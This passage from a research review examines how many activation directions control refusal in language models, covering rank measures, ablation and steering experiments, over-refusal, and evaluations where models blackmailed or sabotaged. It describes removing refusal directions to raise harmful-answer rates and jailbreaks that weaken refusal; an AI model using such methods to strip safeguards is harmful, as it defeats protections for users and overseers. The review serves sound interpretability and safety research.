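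Nakamura also found that the size of a direction is a poor guide to its effect. In Llama, removing the largest direction from a band of middle layers lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 84%, but refusal was 99% after removing the second-largest. Similarly, Pan and colleagues' L14-C6 was only sixth in size but was decisive for PAIR prompts. A low threshold rank could therefore leave out directions that matter for safety.

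Contrasts unrelated to safety also have a low rank. When Nakamura applied the same measure to contrasts such as English versus French, the rank in Llama was 32 to 35. That is higher than the 12 for safety but still under 1% of the model's width.

Changes in the weights show a similar pattern. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, code and scrambled text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest direction of the weight update accounted on average for 4.2% of the update's total squared size after training on instructions, 4.0% after Wikipedia and 3.8% after code, compared with 0.6% for random noise. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, at 9.0%. Weight updates and activation shifts have different ranks, so these percentages do not carry over to the safety residual space. But Altaf's controls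 show that a stronger version of Pan and colleagues' study would need a second model fine-tuned for just as long on data unrelated to safety.

### Two proposals for handling many directions

Pan and colleagues suggest two ways to keep their method usable if the rank rises, but tried neither. One is to analyse training in shorter intervals, by saving the model at several points and fitting a map between each version and the next. If the model learns different behaviours at different times, each map might contain only a few new directions, and the prompts from that interval could help explain them.

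Splitting training into shorter intervals does not reduce the total work. If W₁ and W₂ describe two successive intervals, the whole change is W₂W₁ − I = (W₂ − I)W₁ + (W₁ − I). The ordinary rank of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranks, so the interval ranks must add up to at least the rank of the whole change. If a change of rank 40 were split into ten intervals, the average rank per interval would be at least 4, and higher if later training reversed some earlier changes.

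The other proposal is to group the training samples by domain and analyse each group separately. A researcher could then label the directions shared by all groups just once and look for the rest within individual domains. *DOG-DPO* (2026) makes a similar separation in a training method. It represents each preference pair by the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected answers, extracts a shared set of directions from the largest dataset, and then finds directions specific to each dataset that are perpendicular to the shared ones.

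However, grouping by domain would worsen the shortage of data. Dividing Pan and colleagues' 2,600 prompts equally among ten domains would leave 260 for each map, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

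## Does richer alignment data add directions?

Some kinds of variety in alignment data add directions, at least in a small model. Training on refusals that open with many different words changes the model in more directions than training on refusals that all open alike. The training method also affects the rank of a model's activations as a whole, which rises in supervised fine-tuning and DPO and falls in reinforcement learning. But no published study seems to have measured the effect of adding new situations, aims and reasons to the data, which is the kind of variety Pan and colleagues' conjecture is about.

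### Rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked OLMo 2 and Pythia models through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They ran saved versions of each model on 15,000 passages of web text and computed entropy rank over eigenvalues derived from the last token's final-layer activations. The models' prediction error fell steadily, but their rank went through three phases.

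1. Rank collapsed while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising. At this point the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
2. Rank then grew two- to threefold. Over the same period, the models' predictions came to match the statistics of short word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally, variance concentrated in the leading directions and rank fell. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase.

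The same sequence appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 7B later showed signs of another expansion and contraction. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in rank because one is further through its training.

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues built a much simpler model. One matrix turns an input into d features, and a second turns the features into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They trained it by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. All three phases appeared as long as some tokens were more frequent than others and d was smaller than the vocabulary. Both conditions hold for real language models.

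In the simple model, the features of frequent tokens separate first, and the leading directions of the two matrices line up. The features then spread out as predictions of frequent tokens become more confident, which raises the rank. The features of rare tokens separate last, when there are no spare dimensions, so gradient descent reuses existing directions, each of which grows in proportion to its current strength. Proportional growth alone would keep their relative strengths the same, so rank can fall only if the remaining errors also favour the strongest directions.

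Li and colleagues tested both conditions by removing them. The contraction disappeared when tokens were equally frequent or when there were as many features as tokens. Rank rose and levelled off when a squared-error loss replaced cross-entropy. The simple model has no attention or nonlinear layers, and it assumes that learning from one input does not affect predictions for another. It therefore shows that skewed data and a narrow model can cause the three phases, but not that they do so in a transformer.

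### Rank during post-training

Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of post-training. Entropy rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, rose further during DPO, and fell throughout reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They suggest a different reason for each stage.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model may memorise particular pairs of instructions and responses, which takes up extra directions.
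- DPO's loss has the same form as the losses used in contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Earlier work on image models found that contrastive learning raises rank, because the model gradually finds more directions that separate the two kinds.
- Reinforcement learning may strengthen a few behaviours that earn rewards at the expense of others. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO version when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that its attempts had become less varied.

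These explanations are tentative. To test the first, Li and colleagues took versions of OLMo 2 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on a set of dialogues. The later versions, which had higher ranks, fitted unseen dialogues from the same set better than the earlier ones did, but they did no better on a different set. They had also been trained on more text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank.

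The stages also used different data and always ran in the same order. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only on checkable tasks, so the fall in rank could come from narrower data rather than from the method. Separating the two would require training with each method on the same prompts.

Other comparisons also find that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's internals more than reinforcement learning does, though they do not measure rank. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare models before and after training on reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning created many features that were almost unique to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning created few. The paper also found more features specific to one version in Qwen2.5-7B than in Qwen3-4B, and suggests that larger models develop more of them. That would support the conjecture's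 claim about model size, but two models from different generations are weak evidence for a trend.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the low-dimensional subspaces associated with two faults, repeating text and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Supervised fine-tuning moved these subspaces substantially. Reward optimisation mostly left them in place and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. A subspace can move without gaining or losing dimensions, so neither result shows that rank rose or fell.

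Differences like these also need to be compared with the variation between repeated runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, linked sparse autoencoder latents that were active together in Qwen3-1.7B and compared the 10,000 strongest links before and after training. They measured the distance between two sets of links as the share of all their links that appeared in only one set. After 29 steps, supervised fine-tuning had moved the model 5.7–6.2% from the original and DPO 3.2–3.6%. But two supervised runs that differed only in their random seed were 3.4–3.8% apart. Runs of light reinforcement learning were no further from the original than from one another. Li and colleagues' results for Tülu appear to come from one run of each stage, so it is unclear how much of the change in rank another run would reproduce.

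### The rank of the weights hardly moves

Post-training can change the rank of activations while leaving the rank of the weights almost the same. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after each of 29 post-training stages, such as supervised training of a base model. The singular values hardly changed. Even after one aggressive supervised run, the old and new singular values had a cosine similarity of 0.99993.

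Training can change the stable rank of a layer's outputs without changing the singular values of its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 1, and its inputs have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along those coordinates. The outputs have standard deviations of 100 and 1, so their stable rank is almost 1. If training swaps the two multipliers, the singular values stay the same, but both outputs now have a standard deviation of 10 and their stable rank is 2. A developer who checked only the singular values could conclude that post-training had added no directions, even though the stable rank of the activations had doubled.

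### From repeated openings to a single refusal direction

Li and colleagues' ranks describe how final-token activations vary over general web text, so they do not show whether safety training adds safety directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides the most direct test of how alignment data affects refusal. It studies OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Labunets subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the activation for each harmful prompt. The average of these differences is the refusal direction. The stable rank of the differences, computed without centring, is close to 1 if nearly all of them point the same way. This is not quite the rank of the safety-training shift, because the differences are between two kinds of prompt in one model, rather than between activations for the same prompt before and after training.

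Many refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets argues that this repetition is one reason refusal is so close to a single direction, and traces the effect from the text to the activations.

1. Write the first token of each training refusal as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for that token. The stable rank of this table is 1 divided by the frequency of the commonest opening. It is 1 if every refusal starts alike, and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common.
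2. The loss on the first token has a gradient with respect to the last layer's activation. The gradient equals the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the vector of the correct token. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same vector for "I".
3. Training carries the gradients back through the network. In one experiment, their stable rank at layer 7 was on average 2.3 times that at layer 15, so the variety in the openings survived the journey and even grew.
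4. The gradients change the weights, which changes the activations. Labunets took one tiny training step for each of 60 prompts, recorded how the activation moved, and undid the step. For refusals, the stable rank of these movements was about 1 to 3, close to that of the refusal differences themselves. At layer 7, the movements' leading direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

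The sign of the movement also fits, since steps towards a refusal moved the activations one way along the refusal direction and steps towards a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way.

Labunets also proves a limit on how much stable rank can change between layers. If every example passes through the same linear map, stable rank can grow or shrink by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's largest singular value to its smallest. This gives little assurance in practice, because κ was about 15 for one map that Labunets fitted to the gradients, which would allow a change of more than two hundredfold. Real transformers also apply a different map to each prompt, so the third step depends on the measurements rather than the theorem.

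### Do varied openings make refusal harder to remove?

In the first of three tests of varied openings, Labunets kept the model and 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired the prompts with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings. The gradients' stable rank rose with the number of openings at every layer examined. Only the refusals' wording changed, so it must explain the rise.

The second test compared sets of 80 prompts, selected by how many different openings their refusals had in the dataset. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank of refusal differences, and ablating the refusal direction had less effect on them. Here the prompts also differed between sets, so more varied requests could have contributed to the result.

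In the third test, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in separate runs, and compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings again gave a higher stable rank, mainly in the middle and late layers, and a smaller drop in refusals after ablation. Labunets also tracked the effect of ablation throughout training in two of the runs. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

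With 40 questions, those figures correspond to 22 and 15 lost refusals. The difference is seven refusals in a one-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues' reruns show how much two runs of the same recipe can differ. The experiment is good evidence that wording can affect the geometry of refusal, but not a reliable estimate of how much protection varied wording gives. The attack also removed only one direction. An attacker who knew that refusal used several could try to remove them all, but Labunets did not test this.

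A higher stable rank does not necessarily mean more safety concepts. It rises from 1.25 to 2 if the largest direction's share falls from 80% to 50%, even if no new direction appears. If varied openings do add directions, these probably indicate whether the reply will begin with "I", "Sorry" or some other word, since the activations come from the position that predicts the first word. An auditor would then have more directions to label, but the new ones should be among the easiest.

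Labunets also compared released versions of OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The three versions had closely aligned refusal directions and similar stable ranks for their refusal differences. In Li and colleagues' larger Tülu model, the same three kinds of training raised and then lowered the overall rank of the activations. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that overall rank can change while refusal stays largely the same.

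### New situations and reasons

A dataset can vary its refusals without varying the kinds of request it covers, or the reverse. For example, it might contain sixteen different refusals to one kind of request. Labunets's results apply to variety in refusals, while practical alignment data increasingly has variety in requests.

Some evidence suggests that refusals in different situations use different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the safety refusal direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell almost to zero, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should not simply comply with. Other directions must help to produce those refusals. However, the experiment compared situations within finished models, not models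 trained on fewer and more kinds of refusal, so it cannot show that richer data added the directions.

Alignment data can also vary in whether it explains refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, or on both. Models trained only on explanations wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests across safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples. Explanations probably have more varied openings than stock refusals, so they might raise stable rank in the way Labunets describes, but the paper's comparison measured only behaviour.

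Alignment training now covers much more than refusals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that Anthropic has used since Claude Opus 4.5. These include training on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have), and stories about AIs that behave well. Kutasov and colleagues tested such data on older Claude models, using fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

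Training on about 10,000 situations similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%. Training on advice about users' dilemmas did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, although the advice did not resemble the test. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of constitution documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

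Varied settings helped as well. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to reinforcement learning tasks, without changing the users' requests. The model then improved faster on the test situations, even though the tasks never required the tools.

Kutasov and colleagues report only behaviour, and there seem to be no published measurements of rank or the number of directions for data of this kind. Broader data should add directions if the model learns a separate response to each kind of situation, but might add hardly any if it learns a few principles and applies them everywhere. The success of the advice data suggests that at least part of what Claude learned carries over between very different situations, but the number of directions involved is still unknown.

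The answer could also depend on the measure. Suppose training moves the activations for every prompt a fixed distance along a shared direction, and the same distance along a direction specific to the prompt's domain. All these directions are perpendicular, each domain has the same number of prompts, and the data is uncentred.

| Measure of the shift | 10 domains | 100 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.8 | 2.0 |
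| Entropy rank over eigenvalues | 5.3 | 19 |
| Threshold rank at 70% | 4 | 40 |

The shared direction always holds about half the total, so stable rank cannot exceed 2 however many domains there are. But threshold rank, which Pan and colleagues used, grows tenfold. So a model could have learned one general principle and still need dozens of extra labels. Centring would remove the shared step and raise all three measures.

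### Which training raises rank?

The measured effects differ in what they count, so they cannot be added together.

| Training | Quantity | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO in Tülu 3.1 8B | Entropy rank of all activations | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in Tülu 3.1 8B | Entropy rank of all activations | Falls |
| Refusals with more varied openings in OLMo 2 1B | Stable rank of refusal differences | Rises |
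| Ethical advice, constitution documents and stories | None | Unknown |

The third row makes it more plausible that richer data adds directions, because only the wording of the data differed between runs. The first two rows suggest that later reinforcement learning could offset part of an increase, if the safety shift follows the activations as a whole. Pan and colleagues' DPO run had a higher rank than their supervised run in the last layers, which fits the idea that the training method matters.

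Reinforcement learning could also add directions slowly. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examined a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards the better ones. The gradients from a group lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. But different questions can push the weights in different directions, so thousands of steps could add up to a high-rank change.

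Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training copies of one model on equal numbers of examples from one, ten and a hundred domains, with the same method and several random seeds. They would then measure the shift in every copy on the same prompts, so that a more varied test set could not raise the rank by itself.

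## How many directions control refusal, and do larger models have more?

One direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests in many of the models tested, including some with about 70 billion parameters. Other directions can also control these refusals, and refusals for other reasons depend partly on separate directions. It is unclear whether larger models have more of these directions. In the Qwen3 family, a single direction accounts for less of the refusal behaviour in larger models, but training seems to matter at least as much as size.

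### One direction can be enough

The simplest account of refusal is that a single direction controls it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of thirteen open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and it passed both the ablation and steering tests in every model.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce the behaviour when added and suppress it when ablated. Extra directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked about as well as the larger sets, so the steering dimensionality was 1.

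Wang and colleagues estimated a direction for refusal in three ways and got three different directions. All three controlled refusal in Qwen, and two did in Llama. A steering dimensionality of 1 therefore means that one direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions may work too.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They counted a direction as a refusal direction only if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

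A concept cone is a region in which every direction meets both requirements. Its edges are N perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N, and it contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The definition excludes negative weights because a backward step along one edge could cancel the effect of a forward step along another.

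Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how well each one worked. Cones with more dimensions contained more directions that had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B the results became much worse beyond four dimensions. The dimension of a cone therefore depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

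A five-dimensional refusal cone can come from fewer than five separate mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates add up to more than 1.5, and a harmful request sets both to 1, giving a sum of 2. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum to 1, and ablating any direction between them lowers it further, reaching 0 for the direction halfway between, so the model complies in every case. Adding any of these directions raises the sum, which pushes the model towards refusal. This model has a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one rule for refusing. The directions at the edges of its cone have the weakest effect, as they tended to in the real models.

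Now suppose that one coordinate triggers refusals of requests about weapons and the other of requests about fraud. This model has two mechanisms, and ablating one coordinate would leave the other kind of refusal intact. A real model could combine both arrangements. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that hardly affected one another under ablation, which they regard as evidence of several mechanisms. However, they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

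### Judging harm and refusing

Some directions cause refusal because they represent a reason to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by reading activations at two positions. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows some formatting tokens, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

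Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so these refusals don't distinguish the two directions. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' online summary, describes a test that does distinguish them. The researchers followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

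This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is the correct answer to the question, but models also use it to refuse, so the refusal direction might have produced it whatever the model's judgement was. When a reader asked about this, the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

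Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harm. A monitor that reads this representation can therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions to make safety training more robust.

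A count of every direction that can induce refusal would include both harmfulness and refusal directions, although harmfulness is a cause of refusal. Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, so training data that covers more kinds of harm might add harmfulness directions without adding refusal directions.

### Needless refusals

Models also refuse requests that they should answer, such as translating an alarming sentence. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that activations for these needless refusals span more dimensions than activations for warranted ones. Through the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, needless refusals had a higher threshold rank, meaning that more dimensions were needed to capture 80% of the variance in their activations.

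They also computed a separate refusal direction for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and measured how much of this set the best single direction could capture.

| Model | Warranted refusals | Needless refusals | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

The gap is large only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues say the result for needless refusals is weaker in the other two models. The higher threshold rank is also hard to interpret because activations in the middle layers group mainly by task, and needless refusals fall within those groups. Some of the extra dimensions may therefore describe the task rather than refusal.

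An ablation test gives more direct evidence that warranted and needless refusals share part of their mechanism. Removing the direction for warranted refusals from Llama lowered warranted refusals from 65% to 20% and needless ones from 55% to 25%. Weakening this shared direction to make a model less cautious would therefore also reduce the refusals that developers want to keep.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

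*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, contains the most detailed comparison of refusals. It covers eleven categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that a model cannot properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks or treat it as a person. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals.

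For each category, the researchers calculated a direction as the difference of means between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, though a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions calculated from different samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95. The directions formed two broad groups, one for safety and policy and the other for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

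Despite these differences, steering along any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often Gemma refused. The researchers tested this on 200 prompts, half of which a model should refuse. The table gives the range across all the directions.

| Steering strength | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
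| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |

At strength 10, every direction gave about the same balance between warranted and needless refusals. At strength 30, needless refusals varied widely between directions, so some had a stronger effect than others. The paper's main comparison uses even stronger steering, at which Gemma refuses almost everything, so any two effective directions would look alike. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which barely changed refusal rates even under strong steering.

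The directions had a clearer effect on how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for unsupported requests replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. The general safety direction produced a refusal that called theft illegal and immoral. In Gemma, all refusals from the direction for unsupported requests cited the model's own limits, while 88% of those from the direction for crime cited safety or ethics. The differences were smaller in Llama and Qwen, where some non-safety directions produced mostly safety refusals.

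### What ablation leaves behind

The refusal categories differ more under ablation than under steering. As the previous section described, ablating the safety direction removed nearly all refusals of ordinary harmful requests but left many refusals in the four non-safety categories.

Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with that near-total fall. Joad and colleagues also tested each direction on a pool of refused prompts from all eleven categories. Ablating the general safety direction reversed only 2% of these refusals in Gemma, 14% in Llama and 13% in Qwen. About 65% of the prompts concerned safety or policy, so the figures would have been above half if ablation had eliminated nearly all the safety refusals. Ablating a single direction estimated from all the categories together reversed 70–87%. The paper's evidence that different refusals share a large component is therefore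 stronger than its evidence about what the safety direction does alone.

Wang and colleagues found an even sharper separation when they told models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Ablating the direction for safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals. Ablating sets of up to five directions estimated from refusals of harmless questions did not reliably suppress them either. This second ablation was ineffective in Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent.

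The result does not show that these refusals need more than five directions. The researchers may have found the wrong five, or the behaviour may not depend on a small set of directions. When a model refuses because it was told to, it is following an instruction, and the ability to follow instructions probably affects much of what the model does. This could also explain why the ablation damaged Qwen's answers.

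### How many directions can act as one control

Analysis with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests why different refusal directions have such similar effects. For each of eleven categories, Joad and colleagues ranked an SAE's 16,384 latents by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all eleven lists, and only about 1,200 appeared in at least one. The researchers describe the latents shared by all the lists as a core of refusal and the others as a tail that sets the style or reflects the subject.

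This core may be smaller than estimated. The harmless prompts for ten of the eleven categories came from the same collection, so a latent that was rarely active on that collection could rank highly in all ten comparisons even if it had little to do with refusal. Steering gives better evidence that some of the latents affect refusal. Adding the directions of ten refusal latents raised refusal rates similarly for most categories, while random latents had a much weaker effect.

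A shared core could produce both the different directions and the single control. In a simple model, each category's direction has length one and is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length. One part is a core that all the categories share, and the other sets the style of that category's refusals. Each part then has length 0.71, so any two categories have a cosine similarity of 0.71², or 0.5, which is in the middle of the range found in Gemma.

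If only the core determines whether the model refuses, and the style part affects only the wording, then adding the same amount of any category's direction has the same effect on the refusal rate. As in the previous section's example of a shared direction, the uncentred stable rank stays below 2, even though the eleven directions are different.

The model also explains why ablation transfers poorly between categories. If a researcher ablates the crime direction from an activation that lies along the direction for incomplete requests, the activation's core part is only halved, from 0.71 to 0.35. If that is still enough to trigger refusal, the language model still refuses incomplete requests. Two directions that look interchangeable under steering can therefore differ under ablation.

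The simple model, in which refusal directions share a large core, does not fit every result. Steering along either of two almost perpendicular directions can cause refusal, even though they cannot both contain such a core. Tests that record only whether a model refused also make the directions look more alike, because such tests cannot detect differences in the reason for the refusal or its wording.

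### Do larger models have more refusal directions?

Wollschläger and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At every size, cones with more dimensions contained more weak directions, but quality fell faster in the smaller models. The researchers conclude that larger models appear to support cones with more dimensions.

They suggest that larger models have more distinct refusal directions because their residual streams are wider, with 1,536 coordinates in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. Even the narrower stream can hold 1,536 perpendicular directions, so the number of coordinates alone cannot be the limit. But interference between features falls as width grows, so in a wider model it may be easier to find directions that affect refusal without disturbing anything else.

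*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compares several ways of estimating refusal directions in the Qwen3 family. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of harmful answers after ablation across these methods. One method yields only a single direction, and another required too much compute to run on the 14B model.

| Model | No ablation | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
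|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73–80% | 72–79% | 79–94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 45–52% | 56–83% | 56–92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2–23% | 22–62% | 34–73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0–6% | 9–17% | 12–19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 62–77% | 72–75% | 72–96% |

Winninger concludes that one direction accounts for refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. But the change is gradual, since one direction accounts for only about half of refusals in the 4B model. The 14B result does not show how many directions that model needs, because even five accounted for less than a fifth of its refusals.

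Ablating random directions in the smallest model raised its rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so some of the effect of ablating the refusal direction may have come from general damage to the model. Random directions had no such effect in the 8B and 14B models.

It is also unclear whether the extra directions meet Wollschläger and colleagues' definition of a refusal direction, which requires a direction to induce refusal as well. When Winninger added the directions found in Qwen3 8B one at a time, only the leading one clearly made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second produced some refusals but soon made the output nonsensical, and the other three had little or no effect. The extra directions may support refusal without being able to trigger it.

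Model size alone does not seem to determine the number of directions. Arditi and colleagues' single-direction results extend to models with 72 billion parameters, and *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that one direction still accounted for most refusals in a 320-billion-parameter model, except in some content categories.

### Size, training or method?

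The estimation method strongly affects the count. With five directions in Qwen3 8B, the share of harmful answers was 34% using one method and 73% using another. If the threshold were control over half of refusals, five directions would be enough by the second method but not by the first. The studies also count different things, such as the directions needed together, the dimensions of a region in which each direction works alone, or the categories with their own directions. But differences in method cannot explain the whole pattern in Qwen3, because a single direction had less effect in the larger models under every method.

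Training is the most likely explanation for the difference between Qwen generations. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are almost the same size, yet one direction accounted for most refusals in the older model and at most 23% in the newer one. Qwen3 models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Part of the computation that leads to a refusal may happen during that reasoning, and directions estimated from the end of the prompt would then miss it. If so, the training would make refusal appear to involve more directions because researchers measure it before the reasoning starts.

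Other evidence shows that training matters. Labunets found that more varied refusal wording weakened the effect of ablating one direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that the training objective changes the geometry of refusal and the results of steering. Steering made a Gemma model safer after one form of supervised fine-tuning but failed after a form of preference optimisation.

Size may still contribute, since the trend in Qwen3 is consistent across methods. But models of different sizes in one family can differ in how they learned to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found almost no difference in refusal wording between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In Qwen3, however, the share of refusals that included an apology or expression of regret rose from 14% in the 8B model to 61% in the 32B model. If refusal wording affects the number of directions, as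 it did in Labunets's small model, some of the apparent effect of size in Qwen3 could come from differences in training.

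## Why are many directions harder to interpret than one?

Many directions are harder to interpret than one mainly because each needs its own label and the number of combinations to test grows much faster than the number of directions. Other obstacles arise even with few directions, since a mathematical decomposition can mix up two features as easily as a hundred, and a single direction can be hard to identify precisely. But more directions can make a model easier to understand if each then represents one property instead of a blend of several.

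Pan and colleagues expect interpretation to become "more challenging" as rank rises, but they do not say which of its three parts gets harder.

- Finding directions means identifying the ones the model uses.
- Naming them means working out what makes each one active.
- Checking them means testing what they do, alone and together.

Researchers find the refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so they have a label for it before they find it. Finding a hundred directions this way would require guessing a hundred properties in advance. Decomposing the shift caused by training, as Pan and colleagues did, can reveal directions that nobody thought to look for, but it leaves them unlabelled.

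### Equally good axes can have different meanings

If two of Pan and colleagues' components have equal singular values, any rotation of the pair fits the data just as well. Suppose a space has two coordinates, one for fictional framing and one for role-play, and safety training makes the model respond equally strongly to both. The decomposition could return the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the two features, or the same axes turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

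| Prompt | Readings on the original axes | Readings on the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing only | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Role-play only | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |

A researcher who saw only the rotated axes might label the first "jailbreak framing" and the second "fiction rather than role-play". Prompts with both features or neither would score zero on the second axis. The labels would be accurate, but they would hide the simpler description, in which fiction and role-play are two separate features.

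If the singular values are nearly equal, noise determines which axes appear. The components are the eigenvectors of a matrix whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. If these are 1.01 and 1.00, and estimation error adds 0.01 to each off-diagonal entry, the axes turn by 32 degrees. If the squared singular values were 2 and 1, the same error would turn the axes by only about half a degree.

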